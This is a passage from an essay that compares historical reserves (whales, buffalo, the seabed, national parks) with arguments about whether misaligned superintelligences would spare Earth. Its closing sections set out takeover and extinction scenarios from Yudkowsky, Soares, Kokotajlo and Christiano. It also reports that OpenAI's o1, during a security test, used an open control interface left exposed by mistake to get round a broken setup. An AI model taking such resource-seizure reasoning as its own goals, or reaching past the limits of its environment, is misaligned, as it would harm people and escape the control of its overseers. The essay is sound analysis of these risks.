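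The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, and its 17 in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover 1.23 million square kilometres. It has not finished its rules for commercial mining, and no company has yet applied to it for permission to mine. Forty-six countries want to delay mining until scientists know more about the damage it would do.

### The American licences

Demand for battery metals and China's dominance in refining them revived American interest in seabed mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed it up in American waters and beyond. One stated aim was to counter Chinese influence over seabed minerals. Within days, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to NOAA. The Metals Company also had exploration rights from the Authority through another subsidiary, sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru.

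By late 2026, at least seven companies had submitted about a dozen applications, all for areas in the Pacific. Alberts and Alegría calculate that, within the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas that companies have requested or received from the United States equal about half of those under contract with the Authority. Some of these areas overlap with the Authority's contracts or with the parts it is keeping for developing countries, and some of the American applications overlap with each other.

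NOAA told them that mining is one of the "freedoms of the high seas", which a country must exercise with reasonable regard for the interests of others. On this view, nodules are legally much like fish in open water, and the seabed is open access again. An American licence can exclude other Americans from an area but cannot bind a Chinese company, and the Authority's contracts cannot bind the United States. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese officials dispute the American position.

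The Antarctic agreements have not faced this problem. The United States and Russia helped write them and can veto changes, whereas the United States never joined the seabed regime. Antarctic members also agreed to ban mining when none of them expected to profit from it soon. The seabed's members divided the future income from nodules among themselves rather than ban mining, even though the United States, one of the countries best placed to mine them, had not joined.

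No commercial deep-sea mining had begun by November 2026. In January, NOAA simplified its rules to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. Later that year, NOAA certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, which means only that the application meets the legal requirements for further review. Conservation groups sued on 30 September because the agency had not released the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

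NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the company's separate application to explore and mine, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If it does, an environmental review and another round of public comment will follow, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). At a conference in Japan, NOAA official Erik Noble promised the first mining permit within twelve months, according to industry commentator Amanda van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

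Few companies have so far been willing to pay much for the seabed. On 19 November 2026 the US government auctioned mining leases in its own waters off American Samoa, although the territory's governor had objected that mining there was premature, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Two companies attended but only Wetstone bid, according to van Dyke's *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry* (2026). It won both areas, totaling 31.5 million acres, at the minimum price of $6 million. That is about 19 cents an acre, compared with the $1.25 an acre that settlers paid the government for frontier land. The nodules there seem to contain less nickel, copper and cobalt than those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, although scientists have sampled very few of them. Wetstone has 20 years to determine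 whether they are worth mining.

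## What the cases share and where they differ

Unlike most resources that rivals have raced for, the Antarctic interior and the deep seabed are still almost untouched. The table compares them with twelve other cases.

| Resource | What was left | What protected it | What removed the protection | How long it lasted | How the inhabitants fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowheads east of Greenland | About 1,100 adults in 1828 | Ice; too few whales to repay a voyage | Crews after seals and walrus killed those they met | A few hundred survive | No inhabitants |
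| Antarctic minke whales | About 515,000 around 2000 | Little oil per whale | Depletion of the larger whales | Over 60 years | No inhabitants |
| Remote Indo-Pacific reefs | Sharks, mostly over 1,250 km from a market | Distance | Subsidised fleets, demand for fins | Still there, but shrinking | Britain had expelled the Chagos islanders |
| Maine sea urchins | Catch about 2% of its peak | Distance and a very low price | Strong yen, air freight | Until 1987 | Most divers left the trade |
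| Plains buffalo | Fewer than 100 wild animals | Distance; hides nobody could tan | Railways, then a tanning process | Until 1871; nearly gone by 1883 | Plains nations lost their main food |
| Dry western land | Much of today's 640 million federal acres | Too poor to farm | Irrigation, larger homesteads, grazing and drilling | Much is still federal | Native nations lost nearly all of it |
| Black Hills | Nothing | A treaty; little value to settlers | Gold and a stronger army | Nine years | The Sioux lost the hills |
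| Osage oil | All the mineral rights | A deed, and leases that suited the drillers | Nothing, though outsiders stole income | Since 1906 | Wealth, then fraud and murder |
| Congo forests | Fewer vines, far fewer people | Malaria, distance, no market for wild rubber | Quinine, steamers, air-filled tyres | Until the 1890s | Perhaps 1 to 10 million fewer people |
| Ethiopia | The whole country | A large army with modern rifles | Aircraft and poison gas | About 40 years | Independent until the Italian conquest |
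| Siam | The central valley | Britain and France both wanted a buffer | Nothing; only the edges went | Since 1896 | Kept their own government |
| North Sentinel Island | The whole island | Armed islanders, an Indian ban, no known minerals | Nothing so far | To the present | 50 to 150 people, still isolated |
| Antarctic land | All of it, unmined | Ice, a stalemate, a treaty | Nothing so far | Since 1959 | No native population |
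| Seabed nodules | Nearly all | Deep water, weak metal prices | Nothing so far | Since the 1870s | No inhabitants |

### Five protections

Five things kept exploiters away in these cases: the cost of access, a low price, a stalemate between rivals, an enforced agreement, and armed or legal defence by the people who lived there. Most of the remnants had more than one of these protections.

A low price was the protection that failed most often. It was a major protection in nine of the fourteen cases. It failed completely for the minkes, the urchins, the buffalo, the Black Hills and the Congo forests, and partly for the dry western land. In the three cases where it has held, a ban, a treaty or several kilometres of water also protects the resource.

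Low prices so often failed to protect reserves because prices depend on events that nobody near the resource controls. Tanners in Europe made buffalo valuable, and a tyre patented by John Dunlop did the same for Congo rubber. Whalers turned to minkes without any new use for them, because the larger whales had run out. The rushes for buffalo, urchins and rubber also came quickly, each peaking less than fifteen years after the first sign of a new market.

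High access costs usually protected reserves for longer than low prices did, since someone had to invent a machine or a medicine to overcome them. Sea ice still protects some bowhead whales. But one invention can open everything behind the same barrier. Foyn's harpoon cannon exposed all the large rorquals to whaling, and quinine helped open most of Africa to Europeans. Survival also depended on cost and price together. Railways made the buffalo easier to reach, but did not doom them until there was a market for their hides.

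Stalemates held in Siam and Antarctica, but rivals seldom reached one. Britain and France could have left most of the African interior unclaimed between them but chose to divide it. They left the middle of Siam alone because both wanted a buffer there.

Agreements held best when the parties gave up little by keeping them. Whaling nations wanted the whales too much to set low quotas, and the Soviet fleet hid what it killed. The Sioux had a further problem, because the government that had promised to keep prospectors out gained by letting them in. The Antarctic Treaty has lasted much longer, but no member has yet had a strong reason to break it.

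Unlike whales and buffalo, people could defend their land by force or in court while outsiders still wanted it. Ethiopia is the best example of armed defence, and it fits the worldwide comparison by Ertan and colleagues. But armed defence can become obsolete, as Ethiopia's did in 1935. Legal defence has a different weakness, since the Sioux and the Kiowa had to sue in the courts of the country that was taking their land.

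Counting a remnant's protections can make it look safer than it is, because one event may remove several of them. The discovery of gold made the Black Hills valuable, made the hard journey there worthwhile for prospectors and gave the government a reason to break its treaty, all within about three years.

### Where governments put their reserves

Fourteen cases are too few to establish a pattern, but national parks and other protected areas make a much larger sample. If low value protects land, we would expect governments to have put their reserves mostly on land that few people wanted, and to have shrunk them when someone found a use for the land.

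Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, studied where reserves are located in the 147 countries with at least 100 square kilometres of protected land. They divided each country into squares one kilometre across, then estimated separately for each country how well six features of a square predicted whether it was protected.

| Protected land, compared with the rest of the country | Countries where this holds | Countries where the opposite holds |
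|---|---|---|
| Farther from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Steeper | 107 | 25 |
| Farther from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Higher | 88 | 52 |
| Less suitable for farming | 76 | 56 |
| Richer in species | 50 | 80 |

In the remaining countries the feature made no significant difference. The farming result could be chance, so the study is better evidence that reserves are remote, high and steep than that they are infertile. However, the model included all six features together, so the farming figure shows only what soil and climate add once slope and altitude are known, and steep, high land is usually poor farmland anyway. In Colombia, for example, *Representation of Global and National Conservation Priorities by Colombia's Protected Area Network* reports that the reserves are mainly on high, steep land of low agricultural value and that too few are below 200 metres.

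Joppa and Pfaff also combined the features into a single score, the chance that a square with those features would be protected. In the median country, protected land had three times the score of unprotected land. Strict reserves, which allow the least human use, were on higher, steeper and more remote land than other reserves, but their score was only 1.3 times as high. There are exceptions, such as American wildlife refuges, which tend to occupy low, productive land because they are meant for breeding birds.

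These results make it hard to judge how much a reserve's legal status protects it. A forest on a steep slope far from any road might still be standing without a park around it, and Antarctica might have no mines even without a mining ban. *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas* adds that reserves often occupy land that would have earned little from use, "at least at the time of their establishment".

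### Reserves that governments cut back

Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, counted how often governments weakened the legal protection of their reserves. They searched legal archives in the United States and the nine Amazonian countries and added existing records from 66 others. They found 3,749 legal changes in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Of these, 2,705 relaxed the rules inside a protected area, 698 reduced its size and 346 abolished it.

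These changes removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. Allowing for overlap, they affected an area about the size of Mexico. Governments protected nearly 15% of the world's land at the time, so the area removed equalled roughly 2.5% of what remained protected. Most reserves have kept their legal status so far. But the count is probably too low, because many countries' legal documents are hard to obtain. Of the changes counted, 78% date from 2000 or later.

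Among changes with a known cause, 62% were for large-scale industry, such as mining, oil, logging, commercial farming and dams. Another 28% responded to local demand for land or to land claims. These percentages count legal changes, not area, and one decision can account for many of them. In the United States, 186 of the 269 changes came from one 2016 rule that lets Native American tribes gather plants in national parks, and only 34 were for industry.

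Developers can keep trying after they lose. Congress approved oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in 2017, after 114 unsuccessful proposals in 30 years. Governments can also reverse cuts to legal protection, though this doesn't bring back forest cleared in the meantime. Golden Kroner and colleagues found that governments had later reversed 24% of these cuts worldwide and 67% of those in the Amazonian countries. In 2017 President Trump reduced Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by 85%, and President Biden restored it in 2021.

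PADDDtracker, a database of such changes, extends the count to 2020. It lists more than 4,400 changes in 74 countries, affecting an area nearly the size of India, and puts industry's share at 61%. The growth in affected area from the size of Mexico to that of India probably reflects better records as well as new cuts.

Remoteness also seems to help reserves survive once they exist. Earlier research cited by Golden Kroner and colleagues found that governments in the tropics were more likely to cut reserves that were large and close to towns. In Brazil, they were more likely to shrink or abolish reserves that had already lost much of their forest, so in some places the legal change followed the clearing. These figures fit the idea that governments give up reserves when the land becomes valuable, but none of them includes the value of the land, so they can't show how often it had risen.

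### Runte's "worthless lands"

The debates over the first American parks give more direct evidence of what legislators thought the land was worth. The historian Alfred Runte studied them in his 1979 book *National Parks*. He argued that Congress would create a park only on land it believed had no commercial use, and that a park had to remain worthless in this sense to survive.

Senator John Conness of California introduced the Yosemite bill in 1864 by calling the land "for all public purposes worthless". Supporters of the Yellowstone bill relied on the geologist Ferdinand Hayden, who reported in 1872 that the area had frost in every month, was too cold for cattle and probably held no valuable minerals. Senator Cornelius Cole asked why Congress should protect land from settlement if nobody could settle there. Senator Lyman Trumbull replied that Congress could always repeal the law if the park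 turned out to be "in anybody's way".

In 1905 Congress removed 542 square miles from Yosemite, a third of the national park it had created in 1890, because the land held timber, pasture and mining claims. It added 113 square miles of high, rugged country in the north. According to the National Park Service, the lost land included important winter habitat for wildlife and many of the park's oldest trees. In 1909 President Theodore Roosevelt protected 600,000 acres around Mount Olympus in Washington State, and in 1915, after loggers had reached the area, President Wilson removed the most valuable half. When Congress created Glacier National Park in 1910, it allowed dams and some timber sales there.

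In a 1983 article also called *National Parks*, another historian, Richard Sellars, objected that Runte had defined both "parks" and "worthless" too narrowly. The national park system includes a building on Wall Street and a fort at the tip of Manhattan, which stand on some of the world's most expensive land. Even the western parks had great value for tourism. The Great Northern Railway promoted Glacier because it would carry nearly all the visitors. Sellars thought the speeches about worthless land were a tactic for getting bills passed, and that Runte had taken them at face value.

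Runte answered that Congress had never used "worthless" to mean worthless as real estate. In the preface to his second edition, he wrote that the word told miners, loggers, farmers and ranchers that they were losing nothing they could use. If the speeches had been a trick, he added, the need for one would show how strong the economic opposition was. He also pointed out that Congress reconsidered the boundaries nearly every time major parks turned out to contain important resources, and he compared this to the treatment of the Indian reservations.

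Runte has the stronger argument about how Congress drew the early western parks. Congress chose land that seemed to have no value for farming, logging or mining, and removed some of it from the parks when it learned otherwise. His claim that parks had to remain worthless to survive goes much further, and the best tests of it are valleys that engineers wanted to flood.

### Hetch Hetchy

Hetch Hetchy was a valley in Yosemite National Park with cliffs and waterfalls much like those of Yosemite Valley. San Francisco had been looking to the canyons of the Sierra Nevada for water since 1882. The mayor applied for permission to dam the valley in 1901, and Interior Secretary Ethan Hitchcock refused in 1903. The city waited until Hitchcock had left office and applied again. His successor, James Garfield, approved the dam in 1908, but the dispute then moved to Congress.

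John Muir, the naturalist who had campaigned for the park, led the opposition. In *The Yosemite*, he compared the dam to using cathedrals as water tanks. But only two or three thousand people camped in the valley each year, while San Francisco had about half a million residents. Runte points out that the campaigners also weakened their case by calling Hetch Hetchy a second Yosemite Valley, since their opponents could ask why the country needed two. City engineers circulated a retouched photograph of a calm lake reflecting the cliffs.

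A board of army engineers had found that several rivers could supply San Francisco but that Hetch Hetchy would cost the least. A September 1913 New York Times editorial, *Hetch Hetchy*, claimed that the Mokelumne River would be better and cheaper and that someone had tried to suppress a report to that effect. The House passed the bill with little debate, and the Senate passed it on 6 December after a long debate, according to the National Archives' *H.R. 7207, The Raker Bill*. The Senate vote was 43 to 25, with more than a quarter of senators not voting. President Wilson signed the bill on 19 December.

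The Hetch Hetchy case supports Runte, since the valley lost its protection once a city wanted its water, and saving money was enough to outweigh the park's legal status. But Sellars pointed to later dams that Congress did not allow, at Echo Park in Dinosaur National Monument and in the Grand Canyon. These would also have supplied water or power, so Runte cannot dismiss them as he dismissed the condominiums. Congress dropped the Echo Park dam in 1956, although it approved another at Glen Canyon, which no park protected.

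The parks had more defenders by then. The loss of Hetch Hetchy had helped justify the creation of the National Park Service in 1916, according to the National Archives' *Hetch Hetchy Environmental Debates*, and cars had brought millions of visitors. The land's value for tourism depended on leaving most of it intact, which gave railways, hotels and local towns a reason to oppose a dam, much as an owner of whales has a reason to leave some to breed. The remnants in the fourteen cases rarely had supporters who profited from their survival.

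### Famous cases and missing people

The fourteen cases are a biased sample because they are famous. Historians write about slaughters, such as that of the buffalo, and unusual escapes, such as Siam's. They write less about a stock that a few boats fished modestly for two centuries, or a poor valley that nobody tried to take. The share of failures in the table is therefore not a good estimate of how often remnants fail. The cases are also connected, since steam power and the rivalry between European states affected several at once.

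Some of the surviving reserves may still be lost. Minke whales looked safe in 1965, after whalers had passed them over for sixty years, but they were hunted later. Suppose a hundred reserves each have a 1% chance of losing their protection in any year. After 60 years about 55 would still be intact, and an observer might conclude that most reserves are safe. After 300 years only about five would be left. The Antarctic Treaty is less than 70 years old, and most protected areas are younger.

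Land can also survive when its people die or have to leave. Representative Henry Dawes told the House in 1872 that even "the Indians" could not live in Yellowstone. National Parks Traveler (2014) concedes that they had at least spent summers there, and some Shoshone had lived there all year. Within about a decade, park officials were working to keep Native people out. Britain removed more than a thousand people from the Chagos Islands between 1968 and 1973 to make way for a US military base, and in 2010 declared the surrounding waters a reserve. Letessier and colleagues filmed sharks in those waters, and the islands' former residents could not return.

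## Whether Earth would count as a low-value reserve to superintelligences

Some people who want AI companies to move faster, often called effective accelerationists, think that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Earth has less than 0.3% of the planets' combined mass, and almost all of the Sun's light misses it. If they are right, Earth would be a low-value reserve like the Antarctic interior, and people could go on living here even under misaligned superintelligences, meaning ones whose goals give no weight to what humans want.

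### Seventy-seven dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, answered this claim in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He began with the share of sunlight that Earth catches. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The share is therefore

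R²/(4d²).

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and orbits 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. A Dyson swarm, a hypothetical shell of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light, would need a gap that lets this share through for Earth to keep its daylight.

Yudkowsky compared this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he put at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77. Arnault could send a stranger $77 without noticing, but he doesn't, because he has no particular wish to. A superintelligence that left the gap would likewise have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, so it would need some reason to accept even that small loss.

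Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away, around $100 million by one reader's count, which is more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky replied that Arnault gives it to causes he chose. If he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on. Another reader pointed out that humanity is asking only to keep something it already has, not for a gift, and Arnault presumably wouldn't steal $77 from a stranger.

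But these replies depend on Arnault's generosity or his respect for other people's property. The original claim was that the Solar System's size alone would protect Earth, whatever the AIs cared about, and Yudkowsky is right that it would not. He adds that an AI that cared about people would not need a large Solar System to spare them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

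If a swarm of solar collectors surrounded the Sun inside Earth's orbit, Earth would need a gap in the swarm more for light than for warmth. The collectors would give off most of the energy they absorb as heat, so Earth could still receive about as much energy as it does now. But that energy would arrive as infrared, which crops cannot use.

### Whether any AI would want it all

The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence wants as much energy as it can get. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is that if a company built an AI that settled in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

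He also thinks training on hard problems makes AI systems persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, but a fault kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command to print the string.

This shows persistence at a set task, but a system can work very hard towards a goal that needs few resources. Training also doesn't always produce persistence beyond what it rewards. HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, often takes a long route to a win that is already certain, because its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly.

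Yudkowsky's more technical argument is that training would probably give a mind many separate wants, and that just one want that more energy always serves a little better would be enough to keep it seeking more. This is plausible but unproven. It also need not be true of every superintelligence, since the Antarctic whales would not have been safe even if most whaling companies had been content with a modest catch.

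### Hot dogs, horses and land

Another hope is that superintelligences would trade with people instead of taking what they have. It rests on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
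|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, yet each country saves time by trading. The table assumes that Sylvania's workers stay alive and keep their land.

Suppose that a field feeds one worker, whose labour is worth $50 a day, and that the same field under solar panels would power machines that earn $500 a day. Comparative advantage still guarantees that the worker has something useful to do, but not that he can afford a field that rents for $500 a day. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the principle determines which jobs people should do, not whether the pay will cover what they need. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* makes a related point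 about energy, which people and AIs would both need.

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some work, but that work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

A worker who owned the field could rent it out for $500 and buy food, as long as someone still grew it. Yudkowsky's second example is Native nations, which also owned land. Ricardo's principle does not imply that Europeans would profit more by trading with them than by taking their land. Traders bought buffalo robes from Native hunters for decades, but the trade did not protect the herds or the Black Hills. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) identifies what the principle leaves out, which is that a stronger party gains nothing by paying for goods or labour it can simply seize. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* likewise concludes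 that the principle helps only people who already have some other protection.

The Osage had that kind of protection in the deed to their land. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people in general will have something similar, because humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and so can specialise, and because humans will control the wealth that automation creates. But the second reason assumes that AIs will respect human ownership, which is in doubt.

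The researcher Matthew Barnett raised a better objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He accepted that comparative advantage does not guarantee that AIs will trade, but said Yudkowsky had not shown that they would turn to violence. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't, because the gain would not outweigh even small losses. People would resist an attack, and an AI that robbed them might lose the trust of other AIs. The atoms in human bodies are also easy to find elsewhere. Barnett compared an AI that held back for these reasons to a completely selfish man who obeys the law because breaking it would lose him customers and allies.

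His critics answered that a superintelligence could design microscopic weapons that killed everyone before anyone could react, which would cut the cost to almost nothing. Barnett doubted that the cost would be zero and complained that they had asserted this without arguing for it. His complaint is fair, although Yudkowsky wrote the essay only to refute the argument from size.

However, Barnett compares the cost of violence with the value of the atoms in people's bodies, which leaves out most of the gain. The government fought the Sioux for their land, and then for the gold under it. Superintelligences would likewise want the ground, power stations, minerals and sunlight that people use, which are worth far more than the people's atoms. Barnett may still be right about the cost of violence, but the gain would be much larger than that comparison implies.

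### Earth is where they would start

The reserves that lasted longest were usually hard to reach, and Earth would at first be the easiest place for superintelligences to exploit. Their computers would be here, along with every mine, factory and power station they could use. The Moon would be more like a remote fishing ground.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview how such a start might go. Superintelligences could run robots from a data centre, or coach unskilled workers through building tasks by phone until there were enough robots. Whoever built a robot economy first would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so the pressure to hurry would be great. Kokotajlo expects this to end by default in human extinction because the AIs could pursue their goals better without people, not because they would hate them.

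At this stage Earth would be nearly everything the AIs had, so the figure of one part in 2.2 billion is irrelevant. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would equal that amount in about 13 years.

Growing energy use would cause trouble much sooner. If the energy came from nuclear reactors, using 60 times as much as today, which is only about six doublings, would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, thinks that rapid industrial growth wrecking the climate is a much more important danger than a Dyson swarm.

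Once the machines can build in space, they would have good reason to quarry the Moon and the asteroids before Earth. Launching a kilogram of rock from Earth so that it never falls back takes at least 63 megajoules, compared with about 3 from the Moon. If Earth survived the early years intact, its gravity might protect it for a while, much as deep water has protected the seabed nodules.

That protection would weaken as the machines collected more energy. Taking the whole planet apart would use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week, which a finished Dyson swarm could easily supply. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that machines will have consumed most of the Sun itself within 10,000 years. Earth would thus become a tiny share of the AIs' resources at about the time they could easily spare the energy to reach and use it.

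Being a tiny share of the total has never protected a reserve much. Whalers left minke whales alone only while larger whales kept their ships occupied, which lasted about sixty years. Machines that can build more machines would not stay occupied with richer reserves for that long.

### The biosphere as fuel

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, also used the logic of the break-even stock in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a reply to people who asked why an AI wouldn't just mine asteroids. He argued that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and Earth's living things, so all that matters is whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to collect.

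He roughly estimated that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day, but warned that he had not done the calculation for years. A new calculation can start from the usual estimate that the world's plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, which means about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter. At 18 megajoules a kilogram, burning all of it would release 1.6 × 10²² joules.

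| Plants' energy divided by | Energy per square metre | Days of sunlight at the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's whole surface | 32 megajoules | 2 |
| Land only | 109 megajoules | 7 |
| Dense tropical forest only | roughly 600 megajoules | nearly 40 |

The last column uses the global average of about 16 megajoules a day. Soares's figure is therefore about five times too high for the planet as a whole, close for land, and too low for rainforest.

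Humanity would take about 26 years to use the energy stored in Earth's plants at today's rate, so that energy would be valuable to AIs that were just starting out. The Sun gives off the same amount in about 40 millionths of a second. Even early on, though, plants would not be the best fuel available. Known reserves of coal, oil and gas hold more than twice as much energy, and no one has to gather and dry them first. It seems an AI might burn the forests if it were in a great hurry, or while clearing land for something else.

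In a 2023 question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless (*Transcript*), Yudkowsky said that an AI could start colonising the universe slightly sooner if it first used up all the easily accessible energy on Earth's surface. Christiano calls the biosphere's contribution a rounding error.

Soares gave a second motive, besides fuel, for killing people. Those who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Britain similarly took unprofitable African land to deny it to France. Christiano and Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that watching people would take few resources. Shulman thought that AIs could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using far less than a trillionth of what they had.

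### Caring a little

Soares notes that horses still exist because some people enjoy having them around. Perhaps AIs would feel something similar about people, strongly enough to let them live. Christiano argued for this in a comment on Soares's post. He estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month.

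We can check this using the universe's expansion. A ship leaving now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are today about 16.5 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year each year. A year's delay therefore loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable volume. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion, which is within Christiano's range and equivalent to about $2.60 of Arnault's fortune.

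Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on endangered species, on strangers and on gods that most people don't believe in. He thought many kinds of AI might care at least that much about the civilisation that made them. AIs might also have strategic reasons to be kind. A civilisation that survived could simulate AIs that believe they have defeated their makers, then reward the ones that treated people well. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a small incentive to do the same.

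He still put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50% if AIs took over, whereas he took Soares to think they were nearly certain. He expected most of the danger to come from conflict, either between AIs and people during the takeover or among rival AIs rushing to gather resources, rather than from an indifferent AI collecting spare energy.

Soares replied that his post was only about AIs with no concern for people at all, and added a line at the top saying so. He accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to make an altered version of humanity that suited it better, which he counted as killing us. He thought getting an AI to care even a tiny amount about actual people was almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Yudkowsky made the same claim on Bankless, comparing it to building a computer that usually runs the old operating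 system DOS but occasionally runs Windows 11, which still requires writing all of Windows 11.

The analogy seems too strong for what Christiano was proposing. An AI would need to understand people in great detail to build them a good future, but it could understand them much less well and still leave alone a planet where they already live. Most people could not say what makes a good life for an octopus, yet they would be reluctant to wipe octopuses out. Whether an AI would develop a similar reluctance is a harder question, and nobody yet has the evidence to settle it.

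Yudkowsky and Soares kept to their position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's website, Chapter 5 covers the size of the universe and the value of humans as trading partners, among other topics. In a separate online answer, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that even if an AI spent a billionth of the universe on a wish that "free people" get what they want, its other wishes would distort the result. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might scan people's brains and leave the copies in a simulation, or hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s.

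They compare this with how human conservationists might change nature if they could, for example by removing the parasites that eat animals alive. People have already changed nature on a small scale. Rangers had killed off Yellowstone's wolves by 1926, partly to protect the elk that visitors liked to see, and the government brought wolves back in 1995. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay worried more about an AI that kept people alive in conditions worse than death.

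How much a slight concern for people would protect Earth also depends on how far an AI has expanded. India leaves North Sentinel alone, which requires giving up almost nothing, but is building a port on Great Nicobar despite the Shompen who live there. Likewise, an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people could easily spare Earth once it had the light of many stars. While it still depended on Earth's mines and power stations, leaving them to humans could mean giving up most of what it had. To spare Earth then, it would have to care much more about people, or look far enough ahead to consider a month's delay trivial.

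### Earth as a national park

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader imagined people begging a future AI to spare Earth, and the AI asking why it should when humans set aside only scraps of low-value land as national parks, mostly for their own pleasure. Another reader answered that Earth's share of the planets' mass is probably about the same as the parks' share of Earth's land, or smaller. A third replied that this would not hold if land were weighted by economic productivity.

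Measured by mass, Earth would be a small reserve. It makes up about 0.2% of the total mass of the solar system's planets, while governments protect nearly 15% of the world's land, counting all kinds of reserve. If AIs set aside the same share of the planets' mass, the reserve would be dozens of times the mass of Earth.

Most of the planets' mass is in Jupiter and Saturn, mainly as hydrogen and helium under enormous pressure. If we count only the rocky planets and the large moons, which builders would probably use first, Earth's share rises to about half. Early on, Earth would also have all the roads, mines, factories and power lines. Governments have mostly put their reserves on remote land, so an early decision to spare Earth would be more like turning the Ruhr or the Pearl River Delta into a park and closing the factories than like creating Yellowstone.

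Earth would look more like a low-value reserve late in the race if the AIs were short of sunlight. Sparing it would then mean giving up the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, a smaller sacrifice than any government has made for a park. Earth would look more valuable again if the AIs ran short of rock and metal for building collectors. A decision to spare Earth, like the boundaries of Yosemite, might have to survive several changes in which resource was scarce.

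## Whether rivalry among superintelligences would protect Earth or expose it

If a single superintelligence controlled the Solar System, Earth's fate would depend on what that AI wanted. With several, it would also depend on how they treated one another. An AI that preferred to spare Earth might fall behind rivals that did not, or might take Earth for fear that a rival would. But rivals can also block one another, as Britain and France did in Siam, and they may have to compete for people who can choose between them.

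### A ruler with a lasting stake

The economist Mancur Olson, whose term "roving bandits" Berkes and colleagues applied to the sea urchin trade, contrasted roving bandits with stationary ones. His 1993 article *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* discusses Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed the people in his territory heavily but drove off roving bandits. Most people there seem to have preferred Feng to the roving bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit would take whatever he left, and people who expect to lose everything stop producing a surplus. A stationary bandit keeps other bandits out, so he earns more by taking part of every harvest and leaving people enough to plant the next one. He may even gain by keeping order and mending roads.

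Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to superintelligences that care nothing for people. His example is an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. While governments can still punish the AI, it buys the zinc, provided that people lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. Thompson then asks what an AI too strong to punish would do.

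Suppose that it rules alone and people cannot escape. It can steal all the zinc this year and get S tonnes, but people then have little reason to mine, so it gets only s tonnes in each later year. Or it can tax them and get T tonnes every year. If the AI counts a tonne next year as worth d tonnes today, with d below 1, taxing pays better when

T/(1 − d) ≥ S + sd/(1 − d),

which is the same as

d ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

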